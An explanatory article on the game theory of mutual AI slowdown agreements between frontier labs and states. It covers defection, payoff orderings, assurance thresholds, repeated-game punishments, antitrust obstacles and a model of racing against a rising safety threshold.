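# Defection incentives and the stability of mutual AI slowdown agreements

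## What a mutual slowdown agreement is, and what counts as defection

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Two of these companies may both think that the technology is moving faster than anyone's ability to control it, and each may be willing to slow down if it can be sure the other will too. Without that assurance, both carry on at full speed, since a company that slows down alone lets its rival take the lead. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took roughly this position in 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

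A mutual slowdown agreement is a formal or tacit arrangement in which companies or states each slow or stop frontier AI development on condition that the others do. Defection means advancing faster than agreed. Parties might defect even if a slowdown would make the world better off, because whether each one complies depends on what it expects to gain by breaking the agreement.

The question became practical in 2026, when staff and executives of competing laboratories signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement (Fortune, 2026) and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The US government relied mostly on voluntary measures, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of American rules for frontier AI.

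### What the parties limit

A pause stops capability from advancing, while pacing limits how fast it advances. Amodei asked for pacing, and he expected progress to still seem fast. In either case, the parties have to agree on what to limit. The obvious candidate is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, takes two more from Amodei's essay: the structure of training runs and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

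Parties can also tie the limit to a model's measured capabilities. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes work once the models meet set safety thresholds.

A slowdown agreement could instead cover deployment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

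Whether an agreement limits training or deployment determines what counts as defection. A company that trains a much stronger model and keeps it in-house violates a limit on training but not one on deployment. If that model helps its engineers build the next one, the company's lead grows even as it complies with a deployment limit. An agreement on deployment alone would therefore leave most of the race unchanged.

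### Three ways to fail

In a secret advance, one party secretly goes faster than agreed while the others still comply. The defence against this is monitoring, which means gathering evidence about what a party does, followed by verification, which means judging from that evidence whether the party complies. Both must be quick enough to allow a response within the response window, the time between the start of a secret advance and the point after which a response can no longer restore the other parties' position. A party that stays hidden for longer than that may reach a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the others can no longer undo or counter it.

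Withdrawal means leaving the agreement openly, whether or not its terms allow it. The other parties can start racing again as soon as they hear of it, so the party that withdraws gains at most a head start equal to the time the others need to restart.

A party can also refuse to join an agreement. It may want to free ride, benefiting from the safety that others' restraint produces without restraining itself. It may also doubt that the others will hold back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months, and none did. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

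### Payoffs, best responses and stable outcomes

The temptation to do any of these depends on what a party gets from each outcome. With two parties there are four outcomes. In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, each outcome has a payoff for each party, a number that is higher when the outcome is better for that party. C is the payoff when both comply, T when a party advances alone, R when both race, and S when a party complies alone.

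| | Rival slows down | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Party slows down** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **Party advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

These are one party's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative and come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries.

A party's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rival does. If the rival slows down, the party gets 2.5 by also slowing down and 3.2 by advancing. If the rival advances, the party gets 0.6 by slowing down and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is therefore the best response in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had slowed down.

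A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium in this table. Mutual slowdown is not one, because either party can gain 0.7 by abandoning it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method identifies stable outcomes but does not predict what the other side will do.

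An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given what the others do, without a higher authority to compel it. In the table, this means mutual slowdown has to be a Nash equilibrium. Scott Barrett applied this idea to environmental treaties in 2003, arguing that they work when their terms make both joining and complying worthwhile. Gan applies the same test to an AI pause.

A bare promise fails that test with the numbers above, so the terms of the agreement have to change the payoff from defection. If the rival discovers a secret advance in time and resumes racing, the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, which is less than the 2.5 it gave up. Open withdrawal also yields 1.0 once the rival has resumed racing, and in Gan's model refusing to join yields 1.0 immediately. Defection yields the full 3.2 only if the advance stays hidden or comes too fast for anyone to respond, which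 is why so much of the literature on slowdown agreements is about secrecy and speed.

### Four games from the same numbers

Much of the disagreement about slowdown agreements concerns the order of the four payoffs. Assigning the same numbers to the outcomes in a different order gives four different games.

| Game | Order, best to worst | C | T | R | S | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
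| Prisoner's dilemma | T, C, R, S | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Both race |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | C, T, R, S | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Both slow down, or both race |
| Harmony | C, T, S, R | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Both slow down |
| Deadlock | T, R, C, S | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Both race |

The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual way to describe the AI race. A typical example is the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

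The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if the payoff from mutual restraint (C) exceeds the payoff from racing alone (T). Some argue that it does because a catastrophe would also harm the party that caused it, which makes racing alone less valuable than it looks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, holds that a race carries substantial risks even for its winner, and it assigns payoffs of 5 to mutual restraint, 3 to racing alone, 0 to restraint alone, and somewhere between 0 and 3 to mutual racing. Anyone who doubts that premise, or who thinks the winner could manage the risk, still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

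In an assurance game, a party wants to slow down if it expects its rival to do the same. In the table, slowing down is better than advancing by 0.7 if the rival complies and worse by 0.4 if the rival races. If the rival complies with probability p, slowing down is the better choice when 0.7p exceeds 0.4(1 − p), or when p is above about 36 percent. Monitoring can give a party that much confidence in its rival's compliance without any threat. But mutual racing is also stable, so two parties who would both rather slow down can stay stuck racing.

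In the harmony game, slowing down is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. This happens when joining a race that has already started only adds to the danger. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues find this game when states see the harm from losing control of AI as very large compared with the benefit of winning. Such states would hardly need an agreement, except perhaps to learn that they were both in this position.

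Deadlock is the reverse case: both parties prefer racing together to slowing down together, so an agreement has nothing to protect. It can be hard to tell from a dilemma, because the answer may depend on how far ahead a party looks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who both cut corners earn 2 each per round, while two careful players earn only 1 each, so a single round viewed alone is a deadlock. Over the whole race, though, a careless player also accumulates a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always careful expect 59 each in total, and two who are always careless expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping the loss. Once the accumulated risk is above roughly 13 percent, the careful pair is better off, even though cutting corners remains the tempting choice in every round. Two companies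 in the same race could therefore disagree about which game they are in if one plans by the quarter and the other by the decade.

The two parties may also rank the outcomes differently. In one case that Roussel and colleagues work out, the leader in frontier capability prefers to pause because it fears catastrophe, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. Each party acts on the payoffs it perceives, so a government that thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown will act as if it is in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk.

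### Companies have a government above them, states do not

Companies differ from states in that a government can punish them and so change their payoffs. Suppose a government always detects companies that advance faster than the law allows, and imposes a penalty worth 1.0 on each. In the first table, T then falls from 3.2 to 2.2 and R from 1.0 to zero. Slowing down becomes a company's best response whatever its rival does, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a harmony game.

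Nobody can reliably enforce an agreement on a great power, so an agreement between two of them depends chiefly on the threat that if one cheats, the other will go back to racing. That threat is believable only because the payoff when both race (R = 1.0) exceeds the payoff from slowing down alone (S = 0.6), so a state that discovers it has been slowing down alone gains by restarting. If racing were so dangerous that S exceeded R, that state would do better to keep slowing down, and a rival who knew this would have less to fear from cheating.

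Competition law may bar companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, and agreements to limit output are the standard example. Felstead argues that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. The features that would make a pause hold (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) would also prove an unlawful agreement in court. Safety may not be a valid defense, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that bidding on price would endanger the public.

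Other lawyers are less worried. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that avert a catastrophic risk promote competition and that the law protects them. Clubic also cites a discouraging precedent: the European Commission fined car makers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to cut emissions more than the law required. US officials have said that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the government's model for such cooperation, a 2014 policy on sharing cyber-threat information, does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special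 exemption for AI companies, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on the executives' public statements. The risk of litigation lowers C for the companies, probably most for a binding, verified pact. Vague public promises carry less legal risk but are easier to break.

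Felstead argues that a statute would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but the federal bills that Tam surveys had not yet become law. Even a good statute binds only the companies within one government's reach, so when the rival is in another country, the problem becomes one between states.

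### What the evidence can show

No mutual slowdown agreement on frontier AI has been completed, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models show what follows from a given ranking of payoffs, and how large a penalty would have to be, or how quickly defection would have to be discovered, to change the outcome. They cannot establish the payoffs themselves, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. Laboratory experiments and wargames involve real people and can reveal behavior that models leave out, such as how players react to falling behind, but their stakes are trivial compared with those of a real agreement.

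Technical estimates of monitoring help estimate whether a secret advance would be detected, and how soon. Whether anyone would act on the discovery is a political question, and the best evidence on it is the history of arms treaties, in which great powers have cheated on limits and withdrawn from agreements. Those cases are few and involved different technology. Past intelligence errors are also relevant because states respond to the race they believe they are in, and they have sometimes been wrong about it. The conduct of AI developers and governments is the closest evidence, but the record is short, and much of it consists of public statements by people with an interest in how their rivals interpret them.

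## One-shot models: when pausing beats racing

In a one-shot model, each side chooses once, at the same time as its rival. Unlike in repeated play, neither side can respond to cheating by returning to racing. Both sides therefore pause only if each does better by pausing, even when racing would go unpunished. Whether pausing is better depends mostly on what the modeller assumes about catastrophe.

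### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

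Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the wins it would have had anyway, with probability 1/n, become more dangerous by the same small amount. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams or more enmity lower this level, while a larger µ raises it, because cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning less when capability matters more.

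If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the two best teams. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up could overtake by cutting its own to s − Δ, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e). To deter overtaking, the leader has to lower its safety level to Δ/e, so a team with a narrow lead takes large risks.

With µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

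| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of information is awkward for a slowdown agreement because verification tends to show rivals each other's progress. But the teams in the model have no agreement, and they can respond to a close rival only by cutting corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of especially dangerous races.

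Their model can't show when a team would prefer to pause, because no team in it can choose to stop. It also assumes that a team with maximal enmity considers disaster no worse than a rival's victory, so such a team has nothing to lose by taking risks once it expects to be beaten.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues change both of these assumptions. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost everything, and the harm from a catastrophe may exceed the value of winning. A safe win has a payoff of 1. A safe loss has a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. An uncontrolled superintelligence harms both states by L. (The paper calls this C, but here C is the payoff from mutual restraint.) A win is certain to be safe if the winner paused,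 and safe with probability 0.85 if it raced.

Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It depends on the capability gap Δ and on a number σ for technological uncertainty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Racing while the follower pauses multiplies the leader's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ = 0.1. At parity, P is 0.5 and the leader's new chance of winning, Q, is about 0.82.

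Now suppose the follower pauses. If the leader also pauses, it expects

P + (1 − P)(1 − W) = 1 − W + PW.

If it races, it expects

Q(0.85 − 0.15L) + (1 − Q)(1 − W) = 1 − W + QW − 0.15Q(1 + L).

Pausing is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

0.15Q(1 + L) ≥ W(Q − P).

The right side is what racing gains, namely the extra chance of winning times what winning is worth. The left side is what racing risks: the leader wins with probability Q, loses control in 15 percent of those cases, and then suffers L and also forfeits the victory worth 1. Solving for L gives the leader's threshold:

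L ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − P/Q) − 1

At parity with W = 1, this threshold is about 1.6. If the other side pauses, the leader will pause too if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the other side races, the threshold rises to 8.9, because pausing then leaves most of the danger in place and makes the rival's victory more likely.

The follower's thresholds are higher, since it is likely to lose if both pause. Together, the two states' thresholds define the paper's four "worlds". The table gives the range of L for each world at three capability gaps, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

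| World | Stable outcome | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 2.8 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | none | none | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 4.3 | above 3.6 |

The Trust case is the assurance game, and the Preemption case includes the prisoner's dilemma. The Subversion case arises only when the leader is far enough ahead to win while being careful, so the follower's best chance is to be reckless.

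A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold at parity drops from 1.6 to 0.8, and doubling σ has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures how much the outcome depends on luck.

Somebody always wins in this model, even when both states "pause". Pausing here means developing superintelligence carefully, and the leader still wins with probability P. This is closer to pacing than to the moratorium in the paper's title. A real halt would deny the leader this chance of a safe victory, so the leader would need a larger L before agreeing to one.

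### Arguments that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, derive an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, from a different argument. People who want the United States to race assume that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make the race self-defeating.

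A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to a US AI project has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't grasp what was at stake, but then it would have no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but a project that large would probably be discovered. It could also let its rivals believe they might win, but that would mean a close race with no time for safety. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and building it fast enough to gain a decisive lead would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

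This argument is a good reply to someone who holds both assumptions and ignores the dangers. It doesn't show that the dangers outweigh the prize, since Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. It also depends on states mainly wanting security. In 2024 Amodei, an advocate they cite, wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which is more than survival requires. Racing alone may still be the best outcome for a state with that ambition.

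Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a one-line condition for each game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most important tasks. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

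A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in its chance of being first times the value of being first. If that gain exceeds the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both countries holding back becomes stable, but so is both accelerating. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, for example, the gain is 1.8, so the prisoner's dilemma ends once c exceeds 1.8.

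*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 on the online forum LessWrong, puts the condition in terms of the probability of doom, q, the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth −1, and doom costs L. A side that builds alone therefore expects (1 − q) − qL, which is less than 0 when

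q > 1/(1 + L).

If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a 10 percent probability of doom. If doom is 99 times as bad, it ends at 1 percent. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that claim holds only if doom is no worse than victory is good.

RAND also published a less hopeful model, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both the fastest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding destabilizing "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only once Root adds existential and other systemic risks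 that build up over time. Despite his bleaker starting point, Root agrees with the more hopeful authors about what could end the dilemma. In his model, defection can also mean damaging the rival's project, which a promise to limit one's own training runs wouldn't rule out.

### How sure a party has to be

Showing that a race is an assurance game establishes only that mutual restraint can be stable. A party still has to decide whether to risk it. Let p be the probability that the rival advances. Complying gives an expected payoff of (1 − p)C + pS, and advancing gives (1 − p)T + pR. Complying is at least as good when

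(1 − p)(C − T) ≥ p(R − S),

or, solving for p,

p ≤ (C − T) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

This is the assurance threshold, the highest chance of being cheated at which a party still prefers to comply. The party loses C − T by racing when its rival complies, and R − S by complying when its rival races. In the previous section's assurance game, the threshold is about 64 percent, which matches the 36 percent minimum confidence in compliance found there.

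Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (These values assume that their table lists the column player's payoff first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it puts the chance that its rival will cheat above 8/9. In another example from the same paper, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if the United States doesn't. Either event counts as the worst possible outcome, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of Chinese development at 10 percent or less. Both examples are assurance games, but restraint requires far more trust in the second.

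In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country does better by pausing as long as the chance that its rival accelerates is below 1 minus the ratio of the gain from accelerating to the shared cost. With a gain of 1.8 and a cost of 2, this threshold is 10 percent. If the cost rises to 3.6, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

The LessWrong model has the same feature. With doom 9 times as bad as victory is good, an 11 percent probability of doom is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma, but each side must then be about 90 percent sure that the other will comply. At a 20 percent probability of doom, each can accept a 56 percent chance of being cheated. The post correctly notes that how bad it is to lose doesn't affect where the prisoner's dilemma ends. But it does affect how much assurance each side needs. If a safe loss counts as −3 instead of −1, the 56 percent falls to 38 percent. Fear of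 a rival's victory can therefore wreck an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep, which is probably the strongest remaining argument that the race can't be stopped.

### Where the results are fragile

All these results depend on the risk the parties perceive. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, but a government may estimate the risk differently. If it sees the same speed advantage in racing but puts the risk at 5 percent, its threshold for L at parity with W = 1 rises from 1.6 to 6.8, so a state that would have paused may race instead.

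Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to take the danger more seriously, citing an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against supremacy, which the model requires as an input. The paper also concludes that competition still dominates. The LessWrong post relies on statements by heads of AI companies, among them Amodei and Musk, who have put the risk at 10 percent or more. These statements are more relevant to an agreement between companies than to one between states.

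The models also differ in how much danger a second racer adds. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that holds back while its rival accelerates does not reduce it. The LessWrong post and Roussel and colleagues both assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence and that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser instead keeps going and its unsafe AI can still ruin everyone, joining a race becomes less attractive.

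The effect can be large. Suppose that in the LessWrong model, each side that builds adds its own independent probability q of doom. Once q exceeds 1/L, holding back is better than racing even against a racing rival, which makes the game harmony. With L = 9, that happens at about 11 percent, barely above the 10 percent at which the prisoner's dilemma ends, so nearly the whole range of q that gave an assurance game now gives harmony. If the loser's AI is only half as likely to cause doom, harmony begins at about 22 percent. The post's author makes the same point, without these numbers, in a reply to a reader.

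Someone who favors racing could answer that the winner would stop the loser's project. That is consistent with a decisive lead, but it relies on the lead being that large. If the winner can't stop a dangerous project elsewhere, its advantage is smaller than the case for racing assumes, and a smaller advantage also makes pausing easier.

The assumption that each state is a single rational actor is probably the hardest to defend. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct the choices of their companies. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American governing party also competes for re-election every four years, which may reward decisions that harm the country later. The people who decide may also value the outcomes differently from the country they act for. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a harm of winning, which it would be for most citizens, but the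 few who ended up with that power might see it as a benefit. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post suggests that a decision-maker might hope superintelligence arrives in time to save them from dying of old age. For such a person, racing alone could be the best outcome even if the country as a whole would be better off with a pause.

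## Models of restraint over time: when the threat of a renewed race is enough

Developers and states choose repeatedly whether to slow down. They watch each other for years, and either side can speed up again when it catches the other cheating. A party that breaks an agreement therefore trades a temporary gain for a lasting loss of its rival's restraint. If that loss is large enough, mutual slowdown can be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma.

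### How patient the parties have to be

Suppose two parties play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section repeatedly, earning C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 or S = 0.6 in each period. (Gan attaches these numbers to final outcomes, so treating them as payoffs per period is an extra assumption.) Each party multiplies next period's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for a patient party. Both follow a grim trigger, which means they slow down until either one races, and then race forever.

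A party that always complies gets C in every period, worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T once and R ever after, worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator is the gain from one period of cheating, and the denominator is how far the cheat's payoff falls once its rival races too. With these numbers, δ must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so even a party that values the next period at a third of the present one would comply. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, gives a harsher textbook example, with a critical value of 0.5, in which cheating doubles the payoff from 5 to 10 and punishment reduces it to 0.

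A "period" is the time a rival needs to discover cheating and respond. A company that values a payoff half as much for each year of delay passes the test if its rival needs one year (0.5), but fails if the rival needs two (0.25).

The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that the game ends. A party with a δ of 0.95 would still comply if the game had a constant 66 percent chance of ending after each period. A decisive lead is a worse kind of ending, because a party can bring it about by cheating. A known final period is far more damaging. Neither party has future restraint to lose in that period, so both race. Since both know this will happen whatever they do earlier, they also race in the period before it, and the same reasoning carries back to the start. Rasmussen points out that restraint unravels in the same way if the game is sure to end by some date, even when the exact date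 is uncertain.

This matters for pauses with a scheduled end, such as Gan's main example, Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. If both countries expected an all-out race in 2040, the threat of a renewed race would stop deterring defection well before then. To sustain the pause, they would need to expect some restraint to continue after 2040, or to be in an assurance game, where restraint can hold even in the last period.

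### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The threat to resume racing is believable only while R exceeds S. In Gan's breakdown of this condition, a victim that restarts recovers some strategic control, but it also has to pay for development and makes a catastrophe more likely. In his example, the recovered control is worth 1.2 and the development spending and added risk together subtract 0.8, so the victim does better by restarting. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if one country races and 40 percent if both do. If the second figure were above about 53 percent, with everything else unchanged, the victim would do better to stay paused.

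Tit-for-tat is a milder punishment in which each party copies what the other did in the previous period. After one violation, the parties take turns advancing alone forever. Rasmussen notes that the victim would usually rather overlook the first offense. With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.37, but above that value the victim does better by ignoring the offense.

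The grim trigger has a similar flaw once the parties can talk. After a violation, both would gain by forgiving it and returning to payoffs of 2.5 each, and a party that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proved that in almost any two-player game, sufficiently patient players can still sustain an efficient outcome with punishments they would not both want to cancel.

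In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater could be punished by having to slow down alone for one period while the victim advances. The victim gets 3.2 in that period, so it would not want to waive the punishment. With the numbers above, this deters cheating if δ is at least 0.37, barely above the threshold for the grim trigger. It is much harder to do in practice, because a great power caught cheating would have to verifiably slow down while its rival moved ahead.

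Distrust may also help sustain restraint. In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, players doubt the promises of anyone who has already cheated, which makes forgiveness harder. This distrust allows much more cooperation in some games, but in others it rules out efficient outcomes, however patient the players are.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because racing is the best response to a rival that will race whatever happens. The same is true in Gan's model, and he says his result shows that cooperation can exist, not that the parties will select it. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, very patient players can sustain almost any pattern of behavior. Showing that restraint is an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that it will happen.

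### A race against a moving safety threshold

The repeated prisoner's dilemma also treats every period as identical, but AI capabilities accumulate, and the danger might too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this accumulation in a model of two profit-maximizing firms.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, no disaster can occur. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard, may grow as the frontier moves further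 above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain unsafe until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

If two firms have capabilities A₁ and A₂, the first firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA₁ − βA₂). A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but because α is greater than β, both earn more if they advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate r and pay nothing for development.

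If both firms start at the threshold and pace along it at speed g, each firm's expected payoff per unit of current profit is

C = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, it is

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

When the hazard isn't constant, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard.

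### Low, middling and high risk

The main theorem divides the possible cases at two values of the effective hazard, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

A firm that slows from full speed to ½ loses 1.0 of profit growth if it slows alone, but only 0.5 if its rival slows too, because the rival's progress then hurts it less. In either case, the benefit is escaping the hazard.

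The table shows the resulting payoffs for three constant hazards at a discount rate of 3. The column for pacing alone assumes the firm's lead is too large for its rival to close.

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

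At low risk, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, as in the deadlock game. Either can secure at least the mutual-racing payoff by going at full speed, since its rival can't go any faster, so neither firm would keep a promise to pace permanently. Fudenberg and Koh also show that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome from a tie at the threshold, but only if firms discount the future heavily enough. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the hazard must add up to more than 5, and they don't in the table's example.

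At middling risk, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. They can sustain it with a grim trigger, under which both pace as long as both have always paced, and any departure starts a permanent race. Because each firm sees the other's speed immediately, a firm that defects gains no head start, so the trigger deters defection whenever pacing together beats racing together. The threat is credible, and the race is stable, because racing against a racing rival (0.345) beats pacing alone (0.333).

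When risk is high, pacing alone beats racing, so a leader at the threshold would slow down even if its rival never did. Perpetual racing from every starting point is then no longer an equilibrium. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* similarly finds that if avoiding a climate threshold is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

The unit of time in the model is arbitrary, so a hazard of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own. If the profits of two racing firms doubled every year, one unit of time would be about 17 months, and the two cutoffs would correspond to annual disaster risks of about 29 and 50 percent. Executives who put the total risk from AI at 10 or 20 percent would be well inside the region where firms only race. The parameter values are illustrative, but they suggest that concern for their own future profits may not restrain firms whose profits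 are growing that quickly. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster. A firm that also cared about the people harmed would accept restraint at a lower risk.

### Why a leader might wait

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races at full speed until it catches up. This isn't cheating, and it adds no danger while the leader stays at the threshold, because risk depends only on the frontier. The leader may allow this because the two firms pace together once they are level.

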